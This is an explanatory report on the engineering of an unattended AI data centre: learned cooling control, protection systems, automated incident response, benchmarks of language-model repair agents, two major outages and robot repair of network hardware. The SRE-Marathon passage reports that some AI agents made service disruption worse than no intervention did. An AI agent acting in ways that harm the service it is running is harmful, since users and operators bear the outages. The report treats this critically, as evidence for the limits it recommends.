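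### Recent tests in data centres

The newest data-centre tests are shorter or narrower. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) controlled air-cooling units in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The start-up FLUIX AI (2026) ran the cooling at a small data centre in Tennessee. Phaidra (2026), which Gao co-founded after leaving DeepMind, tested its software on liquid-cooled AI racks.

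| Test | Length | Operating range | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | over 2,000 hours in total | four units for 14 days, all units in a room for one or two days | 14% to 21% less cooling energy for the same server energy |
| FLUIX AI | several months | 2 MW site, lightly loaded | power usage effectiveness improved from 1.36 to 1.27 |
| Phaidra | not given | racks running AI training and other live work | temperature overshoots 75% to 80% smaller |

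Zhan and colleagues report no breach of the temperature limits. Their savings apply only to the air-cooling units, which used 4% to 6% as much electricity as the servers, so the savings equal about 1% of server power. Each room's servers drew about 600 kW, and the illustrative site would need more than 160 such rooms.

FLUIX AI reports no breaches of its service agreement while its software had full control, but the figures suggest that the site was nearly empty. The company estimates an average saving of 17 kW. With an improvement of 0.09 in power usage effectiveness, that saving implies that the computers were drawing only about 190 kW. The customer has since contracted to leave the software in control, which is better evidence of confidence than the projected savings.

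Phaidra and Yokogawa both call their programs "agents", but these are reinforcement learning systems, not language models. *LC-Opt* (2025) tests both reinforcement learning and agentic AI on liquid cooling, but in a simulation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Implementations for Sustainable Operation* also uses a simulation, in its case of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system. A language model may be better suited to working out why an alarm has gone off than to choosing a pump speed every few seconds.

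### How automatic control goes wrong

Sensors drift over time. If a thermometer comes to read 2°C too low, a PID controller will hold the water 2°C too warm while the thermometer shows the target temperature. Comparing sensors can reveal the error. When a single chiller is running, for example, the water leaving it should be almost as warm as the water in the pipe it feeds. Luo and colleagues found that these two readings often differed, then jumped when somebody recalibrated the chiller's sensors.

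Their program learned to compensate for some of this drift. This helps until the sensors are recalibrated, when the learned correction becomes an error. At a site without people, the controller would need a record of every sensor that a robot cleaned, replaced or adjusted.

Learning programs also perform poorly in conditions absent from their training data. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of records from operation under the ordinary control rules, which often chose the same settings. A network trained on those records could predict energy use well without using the settings at all, which made it useless for choosing new ones. The engineers detected this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed in a way consistent with physics.

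The program's advantage was also smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when equipment runs close to its maximum and the program has few options. An AI data centre most needs its cooling in these conditions. Failures under them, such as a stuck valve on the hottest day of the year, appear in the records even less often than the conditions themselves.

One remedy is to train the controller in a simulator, as Yokogawa did. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) applies the same approach to airflow. Zhan and colleagues object that accurate simulators are costly to build and still differ too much from the real building. They trained their controller on past records instead. On their small test rig, two other learning methods saved energy by letting the air get too warm. For an unattended site, a simulator has the clear advantage that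 engineers can simulate a pump failure as often as they like.

Training can penalise a program for exceeding temperature limits. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) cites a method that led to far fewer violations than penalties did. It taught the program to imitate existing control, then corrected the program's actions before they reached the equipment.

Controllers can also work against each other. One air-conditioning unit may add moisture to a room while its neighbour removes it, because their sensors give different readings. A supervisory program might raise the air temperature to save chiller power, causing the servers to speed up their fans. Fan power rises with the cube of speed, so fans running 20% faster use 73% more power. Engineers usually avoid such conflicts by giving each device only one controller and having the supervisory program make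 changes more slowly than the local control loops beneath it.

Safety limits can conflict too. Luo and colleagues' program had 59 limits on its actions, and sometimes no action satisfied them all. The building's manager had to decide which limits were necessary. Without a person to ask, the software would have to fall back on the ordinary rules.

AI training creates a further problem, because chips that work in step also start and stop together. Phaidra describes loads that jump from idle to maximum within seconds, while an ordinary PID loop takes three to five minutes to respond. Its software instead reads the racks' electrical power and adjusts the cooling in under 10 seconds, before most of the heat has reached the coolant. The principle is simple:

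flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity × temperature rise)

A 100 kW rack needs about 2.4 litres of water a second if the water may warm by 10°C as it passes through. If the rack's power doubles, the flow must double too. Phaidra compared its program, which used power readings, with PID controllers that waited for the temperature to change, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from the power readings. In one live test, Phaidra kept the temperature within 0.5°C of its target during a "30-70% load ramp". If that means a rise from 30% to 70% of full load, it is less than half the swing from idle to maximum.

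These swings reach the power supply immediately. If half of the illustrative site's computing stopped for ten seconds, the batteries would have to absorb about 140 kWh, roughly what two electric cars can store. That is a small amount of energy, but the batteries would have to absorb it at 50 MW. A supervisory program that acts every five minutes is too slow to respond to such swings, but it could prevent some of them by starting large jobs gradually.

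The controller also needs power and cooling. If it ran on the site's own AI chips, it would fail when they did. Google's ran in the cloud and needed constant communication with the data centre. An unattended site would need to run the controller on a separate computer on the premises, and switch to the ordinary control rules if the controller failed.

### Why the protection system stays separate

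Engineers rate protection systems by how reliably they act when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and IEC 61511 applies them to process plants such as refineries. The first measure in the table is for functions needed no more than once a year, such as an emergency fuel shutoff. The second is for functions in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
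|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The levels apply to a complete safety function, including the sensor, the logic and the valve or breaker. They deal mainly with harm to people and the environment, so at the illustrative site they would matter most for the gas supply and the generators, and less for overheated chips, which are mostly a financial loss.

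A good protection system makes it possible to use a controller whose reliability nobody can prove. Suppose the controller drives a generator past a safe limit once in ten years, and the protection system fails one time in 200 when this happens. An accident would then happen about once in 2,000 years. With a worse controller that passed the limit once a year, an accident would happen about once in 200 years. This calculation holds only if the controller and the protection system have no common cause of failure, such as a sensor or a learned model that both rely on.

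Proving a learned controller safe enough to do the protection itself would take a very long time. If a system runs for T hours under constant conditions without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ T per hour. The 840 hours at JSR could therefore be consistent with a serious failure every 12 days, and the 2,000 hours at the Chinese data centre with one every four weeks. Showing fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, the upper limit for SIL 1, would take 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one.

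A hundred identical sites could collect those hours in about four months, but only if the software stayed the same. Luo and colleagues retrained their software every day. A simple relay that opens a breaker at a fixed pressure doesn't change, and an engineer can work out how each of its parts might fail. IEC 61508 also advises against using AI to correct faults in functions rated SIL 2 or above.

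Protection systems can also create problems at an unattended site, because a faulty sensor can shut down a healthy machine. If each of the seven generators had one protective sensor that gave a false alarm every ten years, a false alarm would shut down a generator about every 17 months. Designers often install three sensors on a machine and have the system shut it down only when at least two detect a fault. The system can then work with one bad sensor, but somebody has to replace that sensor before a second one fails.

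Protection equipment can also fail without anyone noticing. A fuel valve that has stuck open looks normal until the day it has to close, so engineers test it at intervals. For a single device, the average chance that it will fail when needed is roughly

λ × T ÷ 2

where λ is its rate of hidden dangerous failures and T is the time between tests. A valve that sticks once in a hundred years has a 1 in 200 chance of failing if people test it annually, which is good enough for SIL 2. If they stay away for three years, the chance rises to 1 in 67, and the valve meets only SIL 1. Software can command some of these tests by itself, but a full test of a fuel valve usually means stopping the generator, and a valve that fails the test needs a repair before the generator can restart.

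## Diagnosing faults and restoring service

After a protection system stops a machine, something has to find out what went wrong and get the machine running again. Engineers call this incident response, which consists of detecting a problem, containing it, diagnosing the cause, repairing it and checking that the repair worked.

### One incident from start to finish

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes how a language model that the Chinese internet company was training froze during a routine test. Such a freeze produces no error message, so the monitoring software checks for indirect signs, such as ten minutes without network traffic between the servers.

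The software then collected each server's stack trace, which lists the functions a program is in the middle of running. Healthy servers on the same job have nearly identical traces. The traces that differed all came from one group of six servers that pass work to each other in sequence. The software removed all six, brought in standby servers that had already passed tests, and restarted the training.

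The job was running again before anyone knew what had gone wrong. Several days of stress tests then traced the fault to defective processing cores in two of the six servers. ByteDance deliberately removes suspect servers and restarts the job before diagnosing the fault, because leaving thousands of GPUs idle costs far more than removing a few healthy servers by mistake.

| Step | What ordinary software does | What remains |
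|---|---|---|
| Detection | checks the servers and network every 2 to 30 seconds, watches for stalled jobs | faults with no visible symptom |
| Containment | stops the job, removes suspect servers | limiting how many healthy servers it removes |
| Diagnosis | tests chips and links, compares stack traces | causes that no test covers |
| Repair | restarts, returns to older code, brings in standby servers | correcting the code, replacing parts |
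| Verification | repeats the tests, checks that the job keeps running | faults that appear only occasionally |

### Automatic repair at Facebook and ByteDance

By 2018, Facebook had a program that continuously checked its network switches for missed signals and inconsistent settings. The program tried to fix a faulty device by restarting one of its connections, restarting the whole device, or wiping and restoring its storage. If that failed, it opened a ticket for a technician. Meza gives the program's results for April 2018.

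| Device | Failures repaired automatically | Average wait | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch | 99.7% | 1 day | 3 seconds |
| Fabric switch, which connects rack switches | 99.5% | 3 days | 4 seconds |
| Core device, which connects data centres | 75% | 4 minutes | 30 seconds |

The core devices did worse because many ran outside vendors' software, which was incompatible with the repair program. Anyone equipping an unstaffed site would therefore want switches, breakers and pumps that software can restart and reset.

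The percentages probably overstate how much happened without people. Half of the repairs consisted of turning a port off and on again. But in 4.5% the system alerted a technician to a faulty fan, and in another 4% it assigned a technician to an unresponsive device. Facebook seems to have counted these as automatic repairs. If so, people were still involved in at least 8.5% of the repairs it called automatic.

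ByteDance's system for handling faults in AI training jobs tries the quickest remedies first. If a check points clearly to one server, the software replaces it and restarts the job. If the cause is unclear, the software tests the chips and the links between them. If every test passes, it treats the fault as temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it returns to an older version of the training code, in case an engineer's recent change caused the failure.

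When none of this works, the software looks for a server that computes wrong answers without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. Suppose there are 24 servers, numbered from 0 to 23. The software reruns a small version of the job on six groups of four consecutive servers, and the group containing 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups the servers by the remainder when their numbers are divided by six, and the group with remainder 1 fails. Only server 13 is in both groups. Two rounds are enough if only one server is faulty.

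In 19 large jobs, replacing a server that had failed a check resolved 33% of failures, a plain restart 23%, returning to older code 9%, and the two-round search 1%. A three-month job on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time on useful training, so it lost at least two and a half days to faults and restarts. Recovery took a minute and a half on average after the most common GPU error, but over an hour when the calculations had started to produce invalid numbers.

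These results don't show how often engineers had to step in, because the breakdown for two of the jobs covers only the 249 failures that the software resolved. Returning to older code restores the job but doesn't correct the new code, which ByteDance's engineers then examine. The main diagnostic tool detects only 70% of silent data corruption. It once caused a fault itself, slowing the training by undoing a setting that kept the chips' clock speed constant.

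The method also needs spare servers. ByteDance keeps enough on standby to cover the failures expected on 99% of days. With 24 failures a day, the illustrative site would need about 36 standby servers, or 0.6% of its total. Each unexplained freeze can take eight servers out of service when only one or two are faulty, so the software would also have to test the removed servers and quickly return the healthy ones.

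### AI agents that diagnose faults

A fixed sequence of remedies works on faults that somebody anticipated. An AI agent (here, a language model that can read logs, run commands and decide what to check next) might be able to handle the others.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why diagnosis is difficult. A new version of a payment program fills its memory with data it should discard. The program slows down, so the checkout program sends its requests again, and the extra traffic slows everything further. Restarting the payment program helps for a while, which makes the restart look like a repair. Only returning to the earlier version removes the cause, and recovery isn't complete until the backlog of requests has cleared.

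Researchers break systems on purpose to test agents. *RIVA* (2026) describes AIOpsLab, a test platform from Microsoft Research that sets up a working cloud service, sends it simulated traffic and introduces faults that the agent has to detect, locate, explain and fix. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) instead replays 754 recorded cases covering 57 types of fault. Every agent has the same evidence, but a recording can't show whether a repair would have worked.

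ITBench-AA, which uses data from IBM, tests only diagnosis. Its incidents come from Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across many servers. A model loses points for naming other parts of the system alongside the true cause. This rule makes sense for a site without people, where each wrong answer could send a robot to replace a healthy part. Longer investigations don't necessarily improve the diagnosis. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs the benchmark, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored about 46%.

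OpenRCA is stricter. According to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, a model gets a point only if every element of its diagnosis is correct.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most realistic of these benchmarks. An agent looks after a running online service for about 90 minutes while around 60 faults appear, six at a time on average. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins, so it has to work from a stream of alarms, much like the operator at the illustrative site who faces dozens of alarms from one open breaker. For each fault, the agent gets a third of a point for linking it to the right alarms, a third for then locating the cause, and a third for then repairing it.

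| Benchmark | Task | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SREGym | one fault at a time in a running system | 72.6% for diagnosis, 78.5% for repair | Tian and colleagues |
| ITBench-AA | diagnosis only | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Artificial Analysis |
| OpenRCA | diagnosis only, no partial credit | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) | LLM Stats |
| SRE-Marathon | about 60 overlapping faults, from alarm to repair | 41.3 out of 100 (Kimi K2.5) | Tian and colleagues |

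The best score on ITBench-AA has risen since the benchmark launched in May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, according to Hugging Face. The newest models don't always lead. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is not among the top three, though it took the fewest turns of any model, about 13 per task. The OpenRCA figure is a poor guide to what is now possible, because LLM Stats lists only that one model.

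In SRE-Marathon, nearly all the points came from sorting alarms and locating causes. The best agent linked 78% of the faults to the right alarms and correctly located 49%, but repaired only 1.7% while they were active. No method repaired more than 2.4%. A fixed set of rules with no AI came second overall, with 33.5 points. The winner used rules to group the alarms, then a language model to propose the diagnosis and repair.

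Some agents caused more disruption than doing nothing would have. Tian and colleagues measured how much user traffic failed or slowed down in each run, and compared it with a run in which nobody intervened. The most harmful agent increased the disruption by half, while the most helpful reduced it by nearly a quarter.

The test was hard, though. Each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes before the benchmark removed it, and an agent could act only once every two minutes. Neither of the two models tested, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, was among the strongest available. When each run had five faults instead of 60, the share that one agent handled from alarm to repair rose from zero to 17%, although other conditions also changed. An agent at the illustrative site would usually have fewer simultaneous faults and more time, unless a single cause disabled many things at once.

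There is little evidence from real operations. Amazon and Microsoft both offer agents for this work, but Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems based on language models and found that 14 only advise a person. Six more can investigate but can't change anything. The other two can act within narrow limits. The evidence for one comes from a user study, and the evidence for the other comes from test systems. No controlled comparison shows that real services recover faster with either one.

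All of these tests also concern software. An agent tracing a fault through an online shop has logs from every program involved. A generator has few sensors by comparison, and the evidence of a fault may be a smell of burning or oil under a flange.

### Why a 50% success rate is too low

AI capability is often reported as a time horizon, a measure from METR, which evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this horizon at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is longer than most repairs of software faults take. But at an 80% success rate, its horizon is only about three hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so a higher 50% figure for a newer model would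 mean little until METR has harder tasks.

A site without people needs success rates well above 80%. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, which can be written as

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and P is 80% at three hours, k is about 0.83. The model would then succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about an hour, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. This extrapolates far from two points, and the 16-hour figure is a lower bound. If the true 50% horizon is longer and the 80% horizon stays the same, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is even shorter.

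At the failure rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run, the illustrative site's servers would have about 8,900 interruptions a year. About 64 of these would need significant manual intervention, if the share were the same as in that run. An agent that resolved half of those 64 would leave 32, or one every 11 or 12 days. An agent that resolved 80% would leave one about every four weeks, and leaving only one a year would take a success rate of 98.4%. These figures cover only interruptions to computing jobs, not faults in the cooling or the power plant.

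Repeated attempts could make up for a mediocre success rate, but they help less when an agent that misunderstands a fault once will probably misunderstand it again. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of seven would succeed 99% of the time, and attempts that repeat the same mistake would fall short of that. The agent must also be able to recognise a failed attempt and undo it before trying something else. It can easily reverse a changed setting, but it cannot undo closing a breaker onto a short circuit.

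### Two outages that automation could not fix

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's engineers were doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. A command meant to measure the backbone's capacity disconnected all the data centres. A program should have blocked the command, but it had a bug. A security expert told Communications of the ACM it was alarming that this program could be a single point of failure.

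An automatic safeguard then made matters worse. Facebook ran its own servers for DNS, the internet's address book. Facebook (2021) explains that each of these servers withdraws from the internet when it can't reach the data centres, because that normally means its own connection is faulty. This time they all lost contact at once and withdrew, although they were all still working.

Engineers couldn't reach the data centres through the normal network. A separate "out-of-band" network, meant for such emergencies, was also down, and many of their repair tools needed DNS. Facebook had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security delayed them further. Once the backbone was working again, engineers restored services gradually, because power use at some data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return to full load could have damaged electrical systems. Restoring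 load at the illustrative site would require even more care, because the site has no grid to absorb a sudden change.

The October 2025 fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, began in the automation itself. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program called the Planner that regularly writes a new list of addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other services use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run in separate places and put each list into effect. One copy fell behind and replaced a new list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted that one. This left the database with no addresses and the records in a state that prevented all three copies from applying a new list.

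The three copies provided no protection because they shared the same flaw. Engineers identified the problem within an hour, repaired internal tools needed for the recovery, and corrected the records by hand. They restored the addresses after two hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours.

Most of the remaining trouble came from the recovery. The program that manages Amazon's servers tried to reconnect to all of them at once and was so overloaded that requests expired before it could finish them, then rejoined the queue. Amazon had no procedure for this, so engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the program selectively. Later, automatic health checks classed working machines as faulty because their network settings hadn't arrived yet. The automation took these machines out of service until engineers switched off automatic removal.

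AWS has since turned off the address automation worldwide until it can fix the flaw. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity the health checks can remove. A site without people would need such limits on all its automation, including any AI agent, because nobody would be there to switch it off.

An agent might have helped in both cases. Amazon had no procedure for dealing with its overloaded server manager, and an agent could be valuable for such problems because a fixed list of remedies is useless. At Facebook, an agent already running inside each data centre could have started work while engineers were still travelling, but it would have needed a way to reach the routers without the failed network.

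### An independent path to the equipment

In Facebook's failure, the repair tools depended on DNS, DNS depended on the backbone, and the backbone could not be restored without the repair tools. A site can avoid such a circular failure if, for every item that can fail, at least one tool able to repair it keeps working while that item and everything that depends on it are down.

An engineer can check the condition by listing everything a tool needs, then everything those things need, until the list stops growing. If every tool that could repair a failed item has that item on its list, nothing on the site can repair it. The list has to include power, cooling, network addresses and passwords. During Amazon's outage, for example, some customers couldn't sign in to the console they use to manage their systems.

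The illustrative site therefore needs a second, smaller network that reaches the servers' power controls, the switches, the breakers and the generator controllers. This network needs its own cables and batteries. It must also store the addresses, passwords and last working settings, so that using them doesn't require DNS or a login service elsewhere. The diagnostic agent needs its own computer on this network. If that computer were one server with eight AI chips, it would draw about 16 kW and need 384 kWh of batteries to run for a day. A simpler program that only restarts equipment and restores old settings could run for much longer on the same batteries, and should be available when the agent isn't.

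A second network helps most if it is fully separate from the first. Suppose each network is down for 0.1% of the year, or nearly nine hours. If the failures are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. If a tenth of the failures have a common cause, as in the beta-factor model, that rises to about 53 minutes. Facebook had two networks and lost both, so the 32-second figure would be a poor basis for planning.

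Some network equipment has a further safeguard that needs no second network. The equipment applies a new setting for a few minutes, then returns to the old one unless it receives a confirmation. A change that cuts the connection also blocks the confirmation, so the equipment undoes it. This might have shortened Facebook's outage, but it would not have prevented Amazon's, because no engineer had made a change to undo.

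The second network also gives attackers another way in. Facebook acknowledged that its security measures had slowed the recovery, but judged the added security worth the delay because such outages should be rare. It could also send someone to the router as a fallback. At a site without people, a robot would have to go instead, and it could not depend on the failed network for its instructions.

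## Repairing servers and cables with robots

Software can move a job away from a broken server, but it can't replace the broken part. On an average day, the illustrative site has to replace five or six transceivers and deal with between 9 and 15 servers that have broken or grown old. Companies have begun to try robots for this work, mostly on cables and transceivers.

### Replacing one transceiver

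A transceiver is a slim metal module that slides into a port on a switch or server. The optical cable plugs into its outer end, and a pull tab beside the cable releases the latch.

*Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes how technicians usually repair a failed link at Microsoft's data centres. The first time a link fails, a technician usually reseats the transceiver instead of replacing it, by taking it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This restarts the module and can improve the electrical contact, and it works surprisingly often. If the same link soon fails again, the technician cleans the module and the end of the fibre. The next steps are to replace the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the switch or network card.

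A robot that replaces a transceiver must first find the port. A switch can hold 96 transceivers, and a rack can hold many switches, so hundreds of cables may hang in front of the ports. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments Using 3D Scene Understanding* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft robot that starts with a stored model of the switch, including the position of every port. It then uses two cameras to find the transceiver's pull tab. Tabs differ in shape and colour and bend with use, so the software locates five points on each one and works out their positions from pairs of photographs. Real photographs were hard to collect because data centres restrict access, so the team trained the software on 10,000 computer-generated tabs.

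Then the robot has to part the cables. They are thin and look alike, and the robot can't predict exactly where a cable will end up when touched. Mapping every cable in front of a switch takes photographs from more than 50 positions and a few minutes of processing. For a small area, six photographs give a rougher map within seconds. A planning program searches for the shortest path to the tab, and the gripper pushes cables aside where necessary. It never pushes a cable upwards, because a cable above the gripper could end up in its grasp. The move succeeds if the gripper stops within a millimetre of its target with only the right cable above it.

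Optical fibre is glass and breaks if bent too sharply, so how the robot grips also matters. Hong and colleagues built a narrow gripper that slides between cables, eases them apart and holds the transceiver only where its maker intended. The gripper puts no pressure on the fibre or its plug.

Pulling out the wrong module causes a second fault, so software should first confirm that the chosen port is the faulty one and that no traffic still uses it. Even pulling out the right module can disturb other links, because moving a cable can make it lose data briefly. Robots have an advantage here because, as Hong and colleagues point out, they can report beforehand which cables they will touch, so that software can move traffic off them. Facebook's engineers added a similar check to their switch repairs in 2015, with good results.

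Cleaning a fibre is delicate because the light travels through a core that can be about a tenth as wide as a human hair. A speck of dirt can make a link "flap", or alternate between working and failing, as the temperature, humidity or vibration changes. Fast links take longer to clean. An 800 Gbps link uses eight fibres in one plug, and all of them have to be clean. If a robot cleaned each fibre properly 99% of the time, all eight would be clean only 92% of the time.

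For this reason Microsoft's cleaning robot inspects its own work. A second robot hands it the transceiver with the cable still attached. The cleaning robot separates the two, photographs the fibre ends without touching them, cleans whatever fails the inspection and puts everything back together. It inspects eight fibres in less than 30 seconds, faster than a well-trained person can, and the whole operation takes a few minutes. If the robot can't get a fibre clean, it sends a request for human help.

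Inserting the module depends on touch, because the fit is tight and the gripper may block the camera's view. The robot pushes gently, measures how the port resists, and shifts sideways until the module slides in. *Cable Routing and Assembly using Tactile-driven Motion Primitives* (2023) describes an experiment in which a robot inserted a USB plug in 48 of 50 attempts with a touch sensor in its gripper, and in none of 50 without the sensor.

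The last step is to verify the repair. Software can measure the link's errors immediately, but a slightly dirty fibre may cause no trouble until the room warms up. The site therefore needs a record of every repair, so that a second fault on the same port leads to cleaning or replacement instead of another reseating.

### Microsoft's specialised robots

Hong and colleagues proposed that the software running a cloud service should also direct the robots that repair it. Technicians usually take days to make a repair, or hours when it is urgent, and Hong and colleagues argued that robots could cut this to minutes. They also adapted the levels of automation used for self-driving cars.

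| Level | Who does the repairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | technicians, by hand |
| 1 | technicians using automated tools |
| 2 | robots, for particular tasks, with people supervising or controlling them remotely |
| 3 | robots, for whole jobs, with limited supervision |
| 4 | robots, for every job, with no supervision |

Microsoft's researchers were working between Levels 2 and 3 in 2024, and they thought a whole self-maintaining data centre was many years away. They also expected the higher levels to be easier once Level 2 was working. That seems optimistic, because a robot that fails one time in six may be useful at Level 2, where a supervisor can rescue it, but at Level 4 there would be no supervisor to deal with those failures.

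Sarantopoulos and colleagues tested a robot that had to reseat a transceiver in a randomly chosen port, with the cables rearranged before each trial. It succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (83.3%). Most of the failures happened at the ends of the switch, where ties hold the cables in tight bundles. The robot generally did not harm neighbouring cables.

With only thirty trials, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 94%. The test was also easier than many real repairs. The cables were in a single row with some space between them, and the robot only had to pull the transceiver partly out and push it back. It did not have to clean or replace the transceiver.

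The same software did better in simulation, succeeding in 92.6% of 1,000 random scenes. But there it was given the exact position of every cable and only had to bring the gripper to the tab. The real robot had to work out the positions from photographs and then carry out the reseating.

Microsoft has since attempted harder jobs. *CRAFT*, the web page of its data-centre robotics team, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 AI system. For dense cabling, the team uses two arms. One slides a tool modelled on chopsticks between the cables to open a gap, and the other inserts the transceiver. The tool works without a force sensor or a separate plan for each cable. Khurana, Hogg and colleagues call the method "non-prehensile" in *Chopstick-Inspired Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Datacenter Automation* because the tool moves cables without grasping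 them.

The web page claims a "high success rate" for inserting connectors, but gives neither a percentage nor a number of trials. It also doesn't state whether the GB200 switch was in a working rack. The robots have clearly gained abilities, since replacing every connector on a switch is more than reseating one module, but it is much less clear whether they have become more reliable.

A new cable is harder to fit than a new transceiver because it has to run through channels beside and above the racks. Microsoft left this job out of its early work. The nearest test is *CRAFT* (Chen, Chitambar and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the Microsoft team of the same name. It used two grippers to route a cable around five types of fixture on a board. Rollers inside the gripper let the cable slide through without jamming. Average completion was 84.5% over 160 trials.

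| Task | Trials | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Reseat a transceiver in a real switch | 30 | 83.3% |
| Reach a transceiver through simulated cables | 1,000 | 92.6% |
| Route a cable around fixtures on a board | 160 | 84.5% average completion |
| Insert a USB plug, with touch sensing | 50 | 96% |
| Replace every connector on a GB200 switch | not given | "high success rate" |

These results are hard to compare because each team chose its own task and definition of success. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) now provides a standard test, using a small board of closely spaced network and fibre ports that anyone can build. In one task, the robot moves a cable to the neighbouring port. In the other, it unplugs a fibre, brushes the end on a cleaning pad and plugs it back in. An attempt passes only if the plug is fully seated and no other cable is damaged. The pad is a 3D-printed imitation, so the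 test can't show that the fibre is clean.

### Meta's trials in working data centres

In August 2026 WIRED reported that Meta was testing repair robots in its data centres. Its sources were current and former employees who spoke anonymously, and Meta did not comment on the trials. The table combines details from two accounts of WIRED's report, TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) and Bai's *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (2026).

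| Machine | Site | Task | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Watney robots, each with two arms | Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025 | cabling | people supervise |
| ABB robots with four wheels, a lift and an arm | New Albany, Ohio | reseating components | people supervise, less so in future |
| Kinova Gen3 arm | not given | switching servers off and on, cutting their power | not given |
| A mechanical finger | some sites, already in service | pressing power buttons | an operator triggers it remotely |
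| A wheeled inventory robot | several sites, including Iowa and Virginia | reading barcodes, looking for faults | people check some faults and move the robot between buildings |

The Watney robots are probably the most relevant, since cabling is common and difficult. Bai considers their results promising, but the robots are still slower than people. Workers also complain about the time robots spend recharging. One technician guessed that successful robots could take over up to 80% of the work in some roles, but nobody has measured this.

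Some of the limits are specific to the inventory robot and would be cheap to fix. Its camera is greyscale, so it can't distinguish a green status light from a red one. A colour camera would solve this, and much of the equipment could also report its status over the network. The robot also struggles with corners and with cables on the floor. Meta has few of these robots, so staff move them between buildings, opening the doors and steering by remote control. Automatic doors, or one robot for each building, would eliminate most of that work.

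More seriously, Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots aren't equipped for some jobs, including cabling Nvidia's GB300, a successor to the GB200. This is consistent with Microsoft's demonstration, which involved one switch rather than the cabling of a whole system. Meta's acknowledgement suggests that the newest AI hardware, which would be the most important to repair at the illustrative site, is among the hardest for robots to work on.

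Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the industry has had many pilots but "no provable working solution". Her company is building prototypes for the same work, so she has some reason to criticise rivals, but Microsoft and Meta have published little that would prove her wrong. Bai also mentions earlier industry trials in which robots crushed servers while attempting simple tasks.

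Two Meta employees told WIRED that the company is also developing AI software that would let it hire less skilled people. One technician said managers now want "smart hands" who can follow an AI's instructions. This would be easier to achieve than robot repair because software would diagnose faults and a person would still handle the cables. It could reduce the cost of each intervention but would not change the number needed.

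### Humanoids or specialised machines

Paul Golding of the chipmaker Analog Devices told WIRED that more and more customers want to run their data centres with humanoid robots, because robots can work in the heat and the dark. Those advantages apply to robots in general, not just humanoids. Darkness was a problem for Microsoft's robot because its software had trouble picking out black tabs and cables, though a lamp on the robot should help.

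The better argument for humanoids is that data centres were built for people. A machine with a person's reach and hands could, in principle, use the same doors, ladders and tools, and learn each new job without new hardware. All the robots on a site could also share one stock of spare parts.

Hong and colleagues reject the humanoid form for most data-centre work because, they argue, people are badly suited to it. Racks can be 52 units high, or about 2.3 metres, and removing heavy equipment at head height is difficult even for a skilled technician. Fingers are often too thick to fit between cables, so technicians who can't reach a transceiver sometimes pull on the cable instead. A hand-like gripper would have the same difficulty. Microsoft's researchers prefer many small robots built from common parts, which they expect to be cheaper and easier to repair than one large machine.

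Humanoids also can't yet handle all stairs and doorways reliably. Quanta Magazine (2026) asked leading researchers at two manufacturers whether their robots could manage any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst of Agility, which makes Digit, answered, "Not reliably." Kuindersma of Boston Dynamics, which makes Atlas, did not think the problem was totally solved. Stairs and doorways are less of an obstacle in a data hall than in a home, because the hall has flat floors and its owner can install automatic doors. Flat floors also mean that legs offer little advantage.

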